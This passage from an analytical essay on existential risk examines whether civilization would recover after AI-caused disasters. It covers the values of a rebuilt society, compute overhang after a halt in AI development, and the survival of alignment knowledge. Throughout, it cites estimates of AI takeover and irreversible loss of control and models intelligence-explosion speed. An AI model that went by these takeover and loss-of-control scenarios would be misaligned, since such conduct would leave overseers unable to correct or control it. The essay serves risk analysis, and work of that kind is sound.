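| Rodriguez | 2020 | Collapse after 50% of people die | Extinction within a generation | "Exceedingly unlikely" | Rough calculations, interviews |
| Rodriguez | 2020 | Collapse after 90% die, with nuclear winter | Same | "Very unlikely" | Same |
| Rodriguez | 2020 | Collapse after 99.99% die, with nuclear winter | Same | "Fairly unlikely" | Same |
| Rodriguez | Written 2019–20, published 2022 | Return to hunting and gathering | Industrial society returns | 97–99.99% | Recovery time against natural extinction |
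| MacAskill | 2022 | 99.9% die | Today's technology returns | Well over 95% | Judgment |
| Ord | 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | 2% | Judgment |
| Ord | 2020 | None | Existential catastrophe from AI in 100 years | 10% | Judgment |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | None | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI in 100 years | 0–10% | Review and judgment |
| Essay contest entry | 2023 | AGI-related catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | 45% | Scenario tree |
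| Karger and colleagues | 2022 forecasts | None | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Median forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2023 | None | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% (skeptics), 20% (concerned) | Median forecasts |

The chance that people survive the first generation can't simply be multiplied by the chance that their descendants recover, because the published figures describe different disasters. Most of Rodriguez's scenarios for the first generation leave many people who can already farm, while her recovery estimate starts from a world without farming. MacAskill specifies the number of deaths but not what the survivors would still have. The tournament's threshold of 10% is much lower, and a disaster of that size might not cause a worldwide collapse.

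The time limits differ too. Rodriguez's direct-extinction estimates cover a few decades, Ord's cover a century, and MacAskill's allow as long as recovery takes. A world still without industry in 2100 could count as an eventual recovery for MacAskill and wouldn't count as extinction in the tournament.

People also mean different things by "recovery". Readers of Rodriguez's study disagreed about whether recovery meant regaining the technology of early nineteenth-century England or that of 1945, when people first had the means to destroy themselves. MacAskill's standard is today's technology. None of these standards requires people to regain good institutions or control of their future, so a technologically advanced but permanent dictatorship would count as a recovery.

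The figures also can't be averaged as if they were independent evidence. Aird warns that many of the people making such estimates had probably seen one another's numbers and talked at length. Both of Rodriguez's studies draw on Dartnell's research, and Rodriguez's work informed MacAskill's. If Dartnell overestimated how much people could learn from books, several of these figures would be too optimistic for the same reason.

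The estimates of recovery are mostly about pandemics and nuclear war, and the estimates for AI are mostly about whether a takeover would succeed. Only the essay contest entry directly estimates how many AI catastrophes people could recover from, and it has little detail on what the survivors could do. After an AI disaster, people might have fewer practical skills and less trustworthy records than Rodriguez assumes, which would make her estimates of recovery too high.

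The published figures can still be used in the earlier formula, but only for disasters severe enough to cause a collapse. If one AI disaster in ten caused a worldwide collapse, and one collapse in twenty were permanent, the chance of never recovering from an AI disaster would be 0.5%. With a 10% chance of the disaster and a 15% existential risk without it, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to existential risk. The earlier example assumed a 3% chance of never recovering, which would require six AI disasters in ten to cause a worldwide collapse at the same rate of permanent collapse.

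## Whether the civilization that recovers would have worse values

A civilization that had regained its technology could still keep slaves, persecute minorities or live under a hereditary dictator. A disaster that made such a future more likely could do lasting harm even after a full material recovery.

The argument that a recovered civilization would have worse values runs as follows:

- Today's world is unusually liberal and democratic by historical standards.
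- Liberal values spread through events that could easily have gone another way.
- After a disaster, people would form new values under different conditions.
- Because today's values are better than average, the new ones would probably be worse.

Few people dispute that the present is unusual. As late as 1950, the world had only 20 to 30 democracies, according to Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline*. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy*, found that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its all-time high, though democracy has recently lost ground and *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) describes "deep pessimism" about its future. Beckstead, writing for GiveWell, also counts the abolition of slavery, religious tolerance, women's equality and very low rates of violence among the ways the present is unusual.

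### Regression to the mean

Someone who gets an unusually high score on a test that depends partly on luck will probably score lower on a second try. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even if their ability hasn't changed.

Suppose we could score the values of any civilization from 0 to 100 at the moment it reaches today's technology. Ours scores 80, and the average over all the ways history might have gone is 50. Let *ρ* measure how much of our difference from the average the recovered civilization would inherit, from 0 (a completely fresh start) to 1 (all of it). Its expected score is:

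50 + ρ × (80 − 50)

If survivors inherit half of the difference, the expected score is 65. The result changes with the average, which nobody knows:

| Average over possible histories | Nothing inherited (*ρ* = 0) | Half inherited (*ρ* = 0.5) | Nearly all inherited (*ρ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 77 |
| 65 | 65 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 85 | 81 |

Comparing today's values with those of earlier societies can mislead, because those societies were much poorer and had far fewer schools. The relevant comparison is with the average across civilizations with modern technology, and we have seen only one. If nearly every rich industrial civilization becomes liberal, today's values are typical for this stage of development, and a civilization that started again would probably end up with similar ones.

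MacAskill credits his co-author Fin Moorhouse with the worry that a recovered civilization would have worse values than ours. In the comments on his post about Sisyphus risk, MacAskill said he did expect this. But others had pushed back, and he wrote, "I don't feel like the case here is very strong." He also saw obvious reasons why someone might be biased toward this view. One is presumably that people judge other societies by values they learned from their own, so most civilizations would consider themselves better than average.

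In the same comments, Moorhouse made another argument that doesn't depend on today's world being above average. Like MacAskill's case for a unipolar world, it starts from the idea that many global disasters are more likely when power is spread among many countries. The worlds that suffer disasters would therefore be freer than average. Suppose half of all possible worlds are free and half are centralized, and a disaster strikes 12% of the free ones but only 4% of the centralized ones. Three quarters of the worlds that suffer a disaster are then free. If their recovery led back to an even split, the share that was free would fall from 75% to 50%.

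This argument is less convincing for AI disasters than for wars. Authoritarian governments hide dangerous mistakes, and a single national AI project might have fewer outsiders who could catch an error. But a world where companies race each other may be freer and more reckless than average, so a disaster there would interrupt good values about liberty as well as bad habits about risk.

### Whether slavery could have survived

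In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's main evidence that moral progress depends on chance is the abolition of slavery. But the historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery largely because it was becoming less profitable. If so, other industrial economies would probably have abandoned it too, whatever people thought of its morality.

Later research undermined this explanation. Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that slavery was still very profitable when Britain turned against it. By MacAskill's account, abolition raised the price of sugar in Britain by about 50%. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, equal to 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Enforcing the ban on the slave trade cost almost 2% of national income each year from 1807 to 1867. Britain would have had little reason to spend so much on ending a system that was already in decline.

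A change in moral opinion might still have been inevitable. The historian David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because people who believe in equal rights have trouble defending slavery. MacAskill replies that people can live with such inconsistencies for a long time. For example, the United States conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and its constitution still allows forced labor as a punishment for crime.

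Christopher Brown, a historian of British abolitionism, told 80,000 Hours that there are "very nearby worlds" in which the movement never took off. The American Revolution filled British politics with arguments about liberty and slavery, and American independence took many slave owners out of the empire. In France, people came to associate abolition with the violence of the French and Haitian revolutions. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses chance circumstances, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. Both could be right, since activists needed those circumstances to succeed.

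*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that MacAskill credits moral reformers for abolition and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. The book doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolt in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. The complaint about credit is fair, but it doesn't make abolition look inevitable, because wars and revolutions also depend on luck.

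A bigger difference between this history and a future recovery is that survivors would have grown up believing that slavery was wrong. Even if the first abolition was a fluke, they wouldn't have to invent the idea again. MacAskill asks whether abolition is more like electricity, which people would almost certainly adopt once they had the idea, or like neckties, which became common by accident. For a civilization that remembers abolition, he might also ask how easily people give up a moral belief they already hold.

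Societies sometimes give up moral progress quickly. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. During the Second World War, Germany, one of the most educated countries in the world, used about 11 million forced laborers, and at the peak they made up about a quarter of its workforce. So remembering past moral progress is weak protection on its own when a government wants cheap labor and people feel threatened.

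### Whether wealth would bring liberal values back

The main reason to expect liberal values to return comes from modernization theory, which holds that people worry less about survival and care more about freedom as they become richer and better educated. In *Why the Future is Democratic* (2021), the political scientist Christian Welzel calls the resulting attitudes emancipative values, meaning a high priority on free choice and equal opportunity. He compares illiberal turns to eddies in a larger current. *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, which he co-wrote, reports that younger generations around the world hold these values more strongly than their elders, and that people who hold them are more likely to resist would-be autocrats.

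Other political scientists dispute the evidence. In *Democracy without Democratic Values*, Teorell and Hadenius (2006) found that the results of an earlier study by Welzel and Ronald Inglehart disappeared when they used a better measure of democracy, used a broader index of modernization, or replaced the full set of emancipative values with its core, the desire for liberty.

The evidence that wealth helps democracies last is stronger. According to *The End of History Revisited*, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi concluded that a democracy was secure once it had twice changed governments through elections and had an income above roughly $14,500 a person in 2019 dollars. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development still protects democracies and that most episodes of backsliding ended with the democracy intact. But wealth can only preserve a democracy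 that already exists. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* describes transitions full of improvisation and blunders, and Brookings credits the spread of democracy after the Second World War more to military victory than to an inevitable evolution. Many of those gains didn't last, and Brazil, Chile and several other countries lost their democracies between the late 1950s and the early 1970s.

A rebuilding civilization would be poor, and any democracies in it would be new. Treisman identifies low income and untested institutions as the main reasons for the recent losses, so many of the early democracies would probably fail. The civilization would be much richer by the time it could build advanced AI again. If modernization theory is right, its values would resemble ours by then, and the worst period would come early, when its technology was least dangerous.

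Automation might eventually weaken the connection between wealth and democracy. Garfinkel (2021) suggests in *Is democracy a fad* that industrialization may have encouraged democracy, but that automation could make workers less valuable and give elites less reason to share power. He thinks dictatorship is more likely than not to become the normal form of government again. If so, the world would lose its liberal values even without a disaster, and the disaster would be responsible for less of the loss.

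### How disasters change values

Survivors of most AI disasters would hold much the same values the next day. After the American blackout described earlier, people would still know that slavery was wrong. The danger is that fear and hardship would gradually change those values, or that a much deeper collapse would stop parents, schools and books from passing them on.

For *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (2011), the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 countries how strictly those around them enforced social norms. They called a culture "tight" if it had strong norms and little tolerance for people who broke them. Countries with a history of natural disasters, disease, food shortages or threats to their territory tended to be tighter, and tight countries tended to have more autocratic governments and less open media.

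This fits the idea that disasters make societies less liberal, but it is only a correlation among a few dozen countries. Israel was among the loosest countries in the study despite having fought several wars since 1948. Strict norms also have advantages. In a 2021 study of 57 countries, *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Gelfand and colleagues estimated that by October 2020 loose countries had suffered about five times as many cases per person as tight ones, and almost nine times as many deaths. A tighter society might be less free but better at following rules about dangerous technology.

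Research on war gives more reason for hope. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviews nearly 20 studies covering more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to participate more in community groups afterwards and to behave more generously in experiments. But some of the studies suggest that they were kinder mainly to members of their own group. Survivors of an AI disaster might likewise help their neighbors rebuild but care less about foreigners, minorities or future generations. Much might depend on whether they blamed a rival country or a faulty machine, since they would more readily see the country as an enemy.

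The Black Death had opposite effects on freedom in different parts of Europe. It killed so many peasants that the survivors could demand higher wages or leave for another lord. English landowners tried to stop this with a 1351 law that held wages at their earlier level, but serfdom still faded in most of Western Europe. In parts of Eastern Europe, lords tied peasants more firmly to the land. The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 that a shortage of workers can lead to either result because it gives workers more bargaining power but also gives landlords more reason to use force. The outcome depends largely on whether the government helps the landlords.

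These effects may have lasted for centuries. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) found that the areas of German-speaking Central Europe where the plague killed the most people were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions, and gave fewer votes to the Nazi party in 1930 and 1932. But many towns had blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that these towns also had more anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s. The paper treats the massacres as a sign of existing hatred, so this is better evidence that values can survive a catastrophe than that the plague made them worse.

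Scarce labor might not help workers after an AI disaster. Peasants gained power because lords couldn't farm without them, but a government with working robots could replace dead workers with them instead of bargaining with the survivors. If the survivors had switched off most of their AI, workers would be in a position more like the peasants', and the result would again depend on whose side the government took.

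A disaster could also change the world's values by killing more people in some countries than in others, even if the survivors' values stayed the same. Welzel finds that membership in a "culture zone", a group of countries with a shared cultural history, explains about 70% of the differences between countries in how democratic they are. That share has stayed nearly constant for 120 years. In work published by GiveWell, Beckstead worries that a catastrophe concentrated in open societies would greatly reduce their power compared with authoritarian regimes. A nuclear war between Russia and the West might have this effect, though it would also devastate Russia, an authoritarian power.

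Beckstead rejects the view that modern civilization would be no great loss because it has damaged the environment, increased inequality and stamped out traditional cultures. He argues that people could fix many of these problems with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. The comparison is harder when it includes animals, because people kill billions of them in factory farms every year, and a less democratic civilization that stopped doing so might be better overall on some moral views. One commenter on MacAskill's post added that survivors could study why earlier institutions had failed and avoid bad arrangements that are now too entrenched to change.

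### Existential impact and trajectory change

A recovered civilization with somewhat worse values would not be an existential catastrophe, since it would keep most of humanity's potential. The harm would instead be a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe happens. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a way to separate the two kinds of harm. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these from *P₀* and *K₀* to *P₁* and *K₁*, the total change in expected value is:

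(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is the trajectory impact. In Forethought's example, governments consider forming a strong world government, which would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the existential impact is a gain of 1 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. Someone who looked only at existential risk would choose the world government, even though it would lower the future's expected value by 4.

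The same formula works for disasters. Suppose an AI disaster has a 97% chance of recovery, and the existential risk is 15% both without the disaster and in the second run. The disaster then lowers the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe from 85% to about 82.5%, an existential impact of about −2.5. If the recovered civilization's future were worth 3% less than ours, the harm from that lower value would be slightly smaller than this. If it were worth 5% less, the harm would be considerably larger (about −4.1). If the second run instead had a 25% risk, the future would have to be worth about 17% less for the two harms to be equal.

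Small differences in values could therefore matter as much as the added existential risk, if they last. MacAskill suspects that, for many plausible numbers, the trajectory impact of preventing setbacks is at least as large as the existential impact, partly because he thinks humanity is more likely to survive than to flourish. One of his commenters also thought the trajectory impact more important. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 10%, while ensuring that a surviving civilization achieves the best feasible future would raise it to 80%.

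MacAskill isn't sure whether a setback would make the trajectory better or worse, and the direction of the change matters as much as its size. If a recovered civilization were equally likely to be 20% better or 20% worse than ours, the setback would almost certainly change the long-term future a great deal, but its expected trajectory impact would be zero. If the chance of a worse civilization were 60%, the expected loss would be 4%. The evidence on values after disasters is too mixed to support much more confidence than that.

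Some people doubt that small differences in values would last. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilization would gradually approach the best possible future. If so, it would hardly matter if the survivors started with slightly worse values. Forethought answers that people might discover what is right and not care, or might never be free to act on it. A dictator who never died could steer society toward almost any outcome.

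Forethought expects that values, like dictatorships, are most likely to become permanent when advanced AI arrives. If that is right, the values people hold when they build it matter most. A disaster that made people fearful for thirty years would do little lasting damage if they became tolerant again before building advanced AI, and much more if they built it while still afraid.

### Tomasik's argument about compromise

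In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Tomasik considers the same question from a moral view that gives priority to preventing suffering. He judges a disaster mainly by whether it would make people with different values less willing to cooperate in building advanced AI. In a cautious, cooperative world, even groups with little power could get some of what they want, such as a rule against creating computer programs that might suffer, whereas the winner of a race could ignore everyone else. He guesses that a race might make the future 10% to 1,000% worse.

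He expects most disasters to make war, and therefore a race for advanced AI, more likely. He points out that countries have nearly always developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict. He also thinks the present is a good starting point because, though far from ideal, it is more peaceful and humane than most of history. In his view, a severe disaster would put this at risk, and the conditions that followed could be much worse than today's.

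The writer Simon Knutsson objected that a civilization would have to be good at cooperating to rebuild itself and settle other planets, so its people might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that an authoritarian government could also stop people from fighting, and so could strong loyalty within a group that cared nothing for outsiders. The studies of war survivors give his reply some support.

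Tomasik also considered the possible benefits of a catastrophe. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp became friendlier once they had to solve shared problems. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. People who have suffered might also care more about the suffering of others. Tomasik thought the harms probably outweighed these benefits but called the question quite unsettled.

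In July 2015, he added a correction saying he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes was good from the standpoint of pure negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters. Some disasters, such as an attack with an engineered disease, had a significant chance of killing everyone and not just causing chaos. On that view, extinction would prevent all the suffering that humans might otherwise spread through space. He therefore stopped supporting work to reduce extinction risks. He made an exception for AI because a system that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space itself and might cause just as much suffering there. He still insisted that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, since so many other people care about preventing one.

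Most people reject the moral view that leads to this conclusion. The correction also depends on the chance of extinction, so it does little to weaken Tomasik's original argument about disasters that people survive. After a recoverable AI disaster, humanity could still build advanced AI and settle other planets. His worry would still apply, because the survivors might be less willing to compromise when they did so.

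## The second attempt at advanced AI

People who stopped a dangerous AI system and repaired the damage could still build another one. How soon they started, and how much they knew by then, would depend mostly on how much of the AI industry survived. After the American blackout, nearly all the chips, trained models, research papers and engineers would still be there, so companies could start again as soon as governments let them. After a pandemic or nuclear war that ended industrial production, people would have to rebuild power stations, factories and computers before they could train anything, and everyone who had worked on the first systems might be dead.

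### Starting again after a few years

Owen Cotton-Barratt told MacAskill in a comment that even a ten-year setback could matter, and that setbacks of this size might be more likely than century-long ones. He added that for a short setback, it matters exactly what is set back. An AI disaster might delay new models for ten years without delaying chips. Or it might leave the technology untouched but drive away the people who knew how to test it.

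If the chip industry kept working, there would be few physical obstacles to a quick restart. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent hundreds or low thousands of AI chips almost immediately, enough for a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year.

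The pressure to restart would come largely from rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. By this estimate, if the United States halted alone after the blackout, it would have about a year before China caught up.

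Even if both countries halted, the agreement would become harder to maintain. Chips would keep accumulating, so the longer a country waited before cheating, the faster it could advance. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can last until about month 19. After that, monitoring well enough to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the problem is general. The memory of the disaster would also be fading over the same months.

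The people who would have to decide whether to halt AI development already disagree. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also wrote that his company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A disaster might persuade him of that. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI scenarios. The group wants research on more capable AI to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a long international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. A disaster could bring about the pause without the agreement,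 and the United States would then face pressure to resume before it had learned much.

### Whether a halt makes the next race faster

A compute overhang is a supply of chips that companies could use to train more powerful models but haven't yet. The idea came up in a 2023 debate over a proposal to stop training larger models for six months. As Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains, a pause might slightly slow the discovery of better algorithms, but hardware would keep improving at the same rate. When the pause ended, companies could jump ahead instead of progressing gradually, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new level of capability.

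Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) asks whether a company that stopped would resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been. He thinks the answer is somewhere in the middle but doesn't know where.

The dispute revived in 2026 over the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which proposes that the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while building far more data centers. Tom Davidson calls the result "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year might take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, or a day if it collapsed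 in 2040. Companies could also immediately use any algorithms that the agreement had banned.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of what a halt after a disaster would do. Gan's assumption is milder, since quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed:

| Length of halt | Computing power doubles every | Growth in computing power | Speed-up (AI Futures Project) | Speed-up (Gan) |
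|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 4× | 2.6× | 2× |
| 5 years | 6 months | About 1,000× | About 130× | 32× |
| 5 years | 2 years | 5.7× | 3.4× | 2.4× |
| 5 years | No growth | None | None | None |

A five-year halt could therefore make the next race more than a hundred times faster or have no effect on its speed, depending on what happened to the chip industry in the meantime. Companies buy AI chips because they expect to profit from them, so a disaster that frightened customers and investors would slow the industry's growth. A disaster that wrecked chip factories would stop it.

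*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a member of the Plan A group, defends adding chips. Extra computing power would let companies choose safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in text that people can read. Governments can also guard data centers more easily than they can keep an algorithm secret. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude cap on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. But it cautions that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could do net harm by using up political support and the lead over rivals while chips pile up. Another member of the group estimates a 50% chance that an international deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. A halt after a disaster would probably resemble the crude cap, because governments would have to improvise it.

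To make a breakdown less dangerous, Plan A would put most new American data centers in Mongolia and most new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's. Davidson doubts that governments would actually destroy them. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. He leans toward stopping the construction of chips and chip factories first and letting software improve slowly, because the world could still build more chips later but would find it very hard to give them up once they were built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that the most efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

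The kind of halt that follows a disaster might depend on the damage. If the disaster shut down chip factories, the halt would be more like Davidson's alternative. But if governments banned only the training of new models, data centers would keep growing to serve existing customers, and computing power for a second attempt would accumulate without the safeguards in Plan A.

#### Evidence from other technologies

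There is little historical evidence that technologies return to their old trend after a halt. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), from AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that outside events had stopped, whose main inputs had kept improving, and which had then returned to its old trend. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, because the next design required engineers to make three changes at once.

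The article suggests several reasons for this. Governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974, American scientists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed the next year, it was under strict guidelines. Investors and students also move to other fields, and students return more slowly than investors. Halting a technology also slows improvement in its inputs if it accounts for much of the demand for them. Halting work on very fast cars would barely affect jet engines, because those cars make up almost none of the market, but AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips.

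These are good reasons to expect a slower restart after a disaster that turned the public against AI, but they are weaker if countries are racing to develop it. No country needed faster cars to protect itself from a rival, whereas a government that feared falling behind in AI could quickly lift a ban and pay engineers to return. AI can also increasingly do research on itself, which none of the other technologies could.

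*Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes the claim that an overhang makes a pause more dangerous than no pause. That claim assumes, among other things, that lessons from weaker models would still apply to dangerous ones. If they didn't, gradual progress would have little advantage over a sudden jump.

#### A model in which catching up is safer

In the model from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a faster restart can even reduce the danger. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Some of the danger comes from every month that a capable model is in use, and some from every step to a more capable one. A company that pauses while chips accumulate will move faster when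 it resumes, so it will spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose that safety research accomplishes nothing, so that time alone brings no protection. The change in the total hazard is then:

hazard while waiting − hazard avoided by moving faster afterwards

If the total hazard is *H*, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At full speed, *H* is about 1.386. A 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.028 to *H* while the company waits and removes 0.201 later, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the pause is by then more dangerous.

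An AI disaster could easily happen that late. But if people responded by switching off the most capable models, they would remove most of the hazard of waiting, and in Gan's model even a late pause would lower the risk.

This result assumes that a step to a more capable model is equally dangerous however quickly people take it. Gan notes that if the danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up could add risk. Davidson is concerned about this kind of danger. Nobody would have time to test a model during an intelligence explosion that lasted a day, or to notice that another project had started one.

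Companies could use the extra chips for safety instead of speed. Gan calculates that after a one-year halt in which computing power quadrupled, a company could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. A company with no competitors might well do this, but two that were nearly level would each worry that the other was using all its computing power to get ahead.

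An overhang would therefore be most dangerous if the halt lasted several years while data center construction continued, then ended suddenly because a rival had resumed. The danger would be much smaller after a halt of a few months, or after a longer one that also stopped the chip industry.

### Starting again after several generations

If a collapse left the world without industry, no stock of working chips would remain to speed up the second attempt. MacAskill also thinks most knowledge about aligning AI would disappear unless people made a special effort to preserve it.

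Most of that knowledge exists only in digital form. A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge, which leaks, and a consumer drive may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts deteriorate, and after several decades starting one safely can require a specialist laboratory. Anyone who recovered the files would still need a working computer with compatible software, and some software won't run until it contacts its maker's server. Old computers also fail as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack.

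GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has tried to guard against such losses. Its Arctic Code Vault stores copies of public software projects on film in a former coal mine in Svalbard, Norway. GitHub intends the film to last 500 to 1,000 years. Survivors would have to find the mine, read the film and build computers able to run the code. The first snapshot dates from February 2020, before the release of GPT-3, so it contains little about the kinds of AI that worry people now.

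Researchers also know many things they never write down, such as which training methods fail in practice and how to interpret a model's odd behavior. Unlike subsistence farming, alignment research is a skill very few people have. If the field had 2,000 researchers and a pandemic killed 99% of humanity, about 20 would survive, scattered around the world and mostly busy finding food.

#### How much would survivors recover

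Several readers of MacAskill's post were more hopeful. One pointed out that digital files can outlast any single device, much as human DNA outlasts the people who carry it. A few gigabytes of papers cost almost nothing to copy, and people could keep moving them to newer drives. That would require someone to keep making drives, or at least to keep old ones running. Another reader said the most important ideas in AI could be compressed into a small book, though applying them would be laborious. This reader also thought that civilization would probably recover within a century and that many books would survive.

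The claim about the small book is plausible for the basic design of a language model, which a few papers describe, but not for a trained model. DeepSeek-V3 consists of 671 billion numbers, which would fill more than two million 300-page books at a thousand numbers to a page. A trained model could therefore hardly be preserved on paper, and anyone working from the printed method would have to train a new one.

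A third reader argued that people would try very hard to recover what their predecessors knew. Historians would be fascinated by a lost civilization more advanced than their own, and investors and scientists would have an even stronger motive, since knowing which technologies had once worked would be worth a fortune. This seems right, so people would probably know early on that advanced AI was possible. But the motive is stronger for knowledge about building AI than about making it safe. A recovered design for a language model could make someone rich, while a paper on detecting deception would mainly interest people who were already worried about AI.

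Cotton-Barratt suggested that the danger may depend on how much alignment knowledge people lose compared with other AI knowledge. The worst case might then be forgetting how to align AI but remembering how to build it. But he also wondered whether remembering how to build AI might help, because people could then work on alignment using capable models. Another commenter thought that people able to build powerful AI might well rediscover alignment along the way, because some current techniques, such as training models with rewards, are used both to build AI and to align it.

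These comments mostly assume that people had already aligned a superintelligence and so had a solution that could be lost. If less capable AI caused a disaster before that point, the most valuable knowledge to preserve might be a record of what the system did and which safeguards failed.

One reader expected survivors to try hard to preserve the files of any aligned superintelligence and to rely on its advice for the first few decades. But after a failed AI takeover, people might try just as hard to destroy every copy of the system they had fought, along with harmless systems.

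### Whether the second attempt would be more dangerous

MacAskill uses a hypothetical risk of 5% on the first attempt and 20% on the second to illustrate regression to the mean, since he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well. He says the second attempt could also be riskier because the survivors might be poorly governed, have depleted natural resources, or inherit dangerous technologies without the safety culture that had grown up around them.

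An AI disaster could reverse this reasoning, because societies that suffer one are probably more reckless than average, while those that survive the arrival of superintelligence are probably more careful. Suppose half of all societies are careful, with a 5% existential risk from AI, and half are reckless, with a 35% risk, so the average is 20%. About 59% of the societies that survive their first run are careful, so their average risk in a second run would be about 17% if they stayed the same. Replacing each one with a randomly chosen society would raise that to 20%. Now suppose careful societies have a 10% chance of an earlier AI disaster and reckless ones a 40% chance. Of the societies that have the disaster, 80% are reckless, and their average risk without it would have been 29%. Replacing each one with a randomly chosen society would lower that to 20%.

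This argument applies only if the collapse is deep enough for a new society to replace the old one. After the blackout, the same companies and governments would still be making the decisions. If they had been reckless before, the second attempt would be safer only if the disaster had changed them.

Haste would be a problem after either kind of disaster. Companies that resumed after a few years would be racing known rivals, perhaps with a large stock of unused chips. A civilization that recovered after centuries would know from the start that AI was worth pursuing. The first civilization took about 80 years to get from early electronic computers to the systems of the 2020s, and the second could avoid the periods of doubt about whether neural networks would ever be useful. The reader who expected survivors to recover old knowledge thought they might invest in AI earlier and make faster progress,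 but also that faster growth might make people less inclined to fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

Knowing that AI was dangerous could make the second attempt safer, since people might design laws for it before anyone could build it. MacAskill doubts that memories would help much over long periods, since he doesn't think the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for Covid. A commenter replied that earlier pandemics probably did improve the response to Covid, pointing to how quickly scientists developed vaccines. Both may be right, because scientists kept studying viruses between pandemics, while most governments stopped worrying about them. A civilization without computers would go centuries without any AI to study.

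#### Time against institutions

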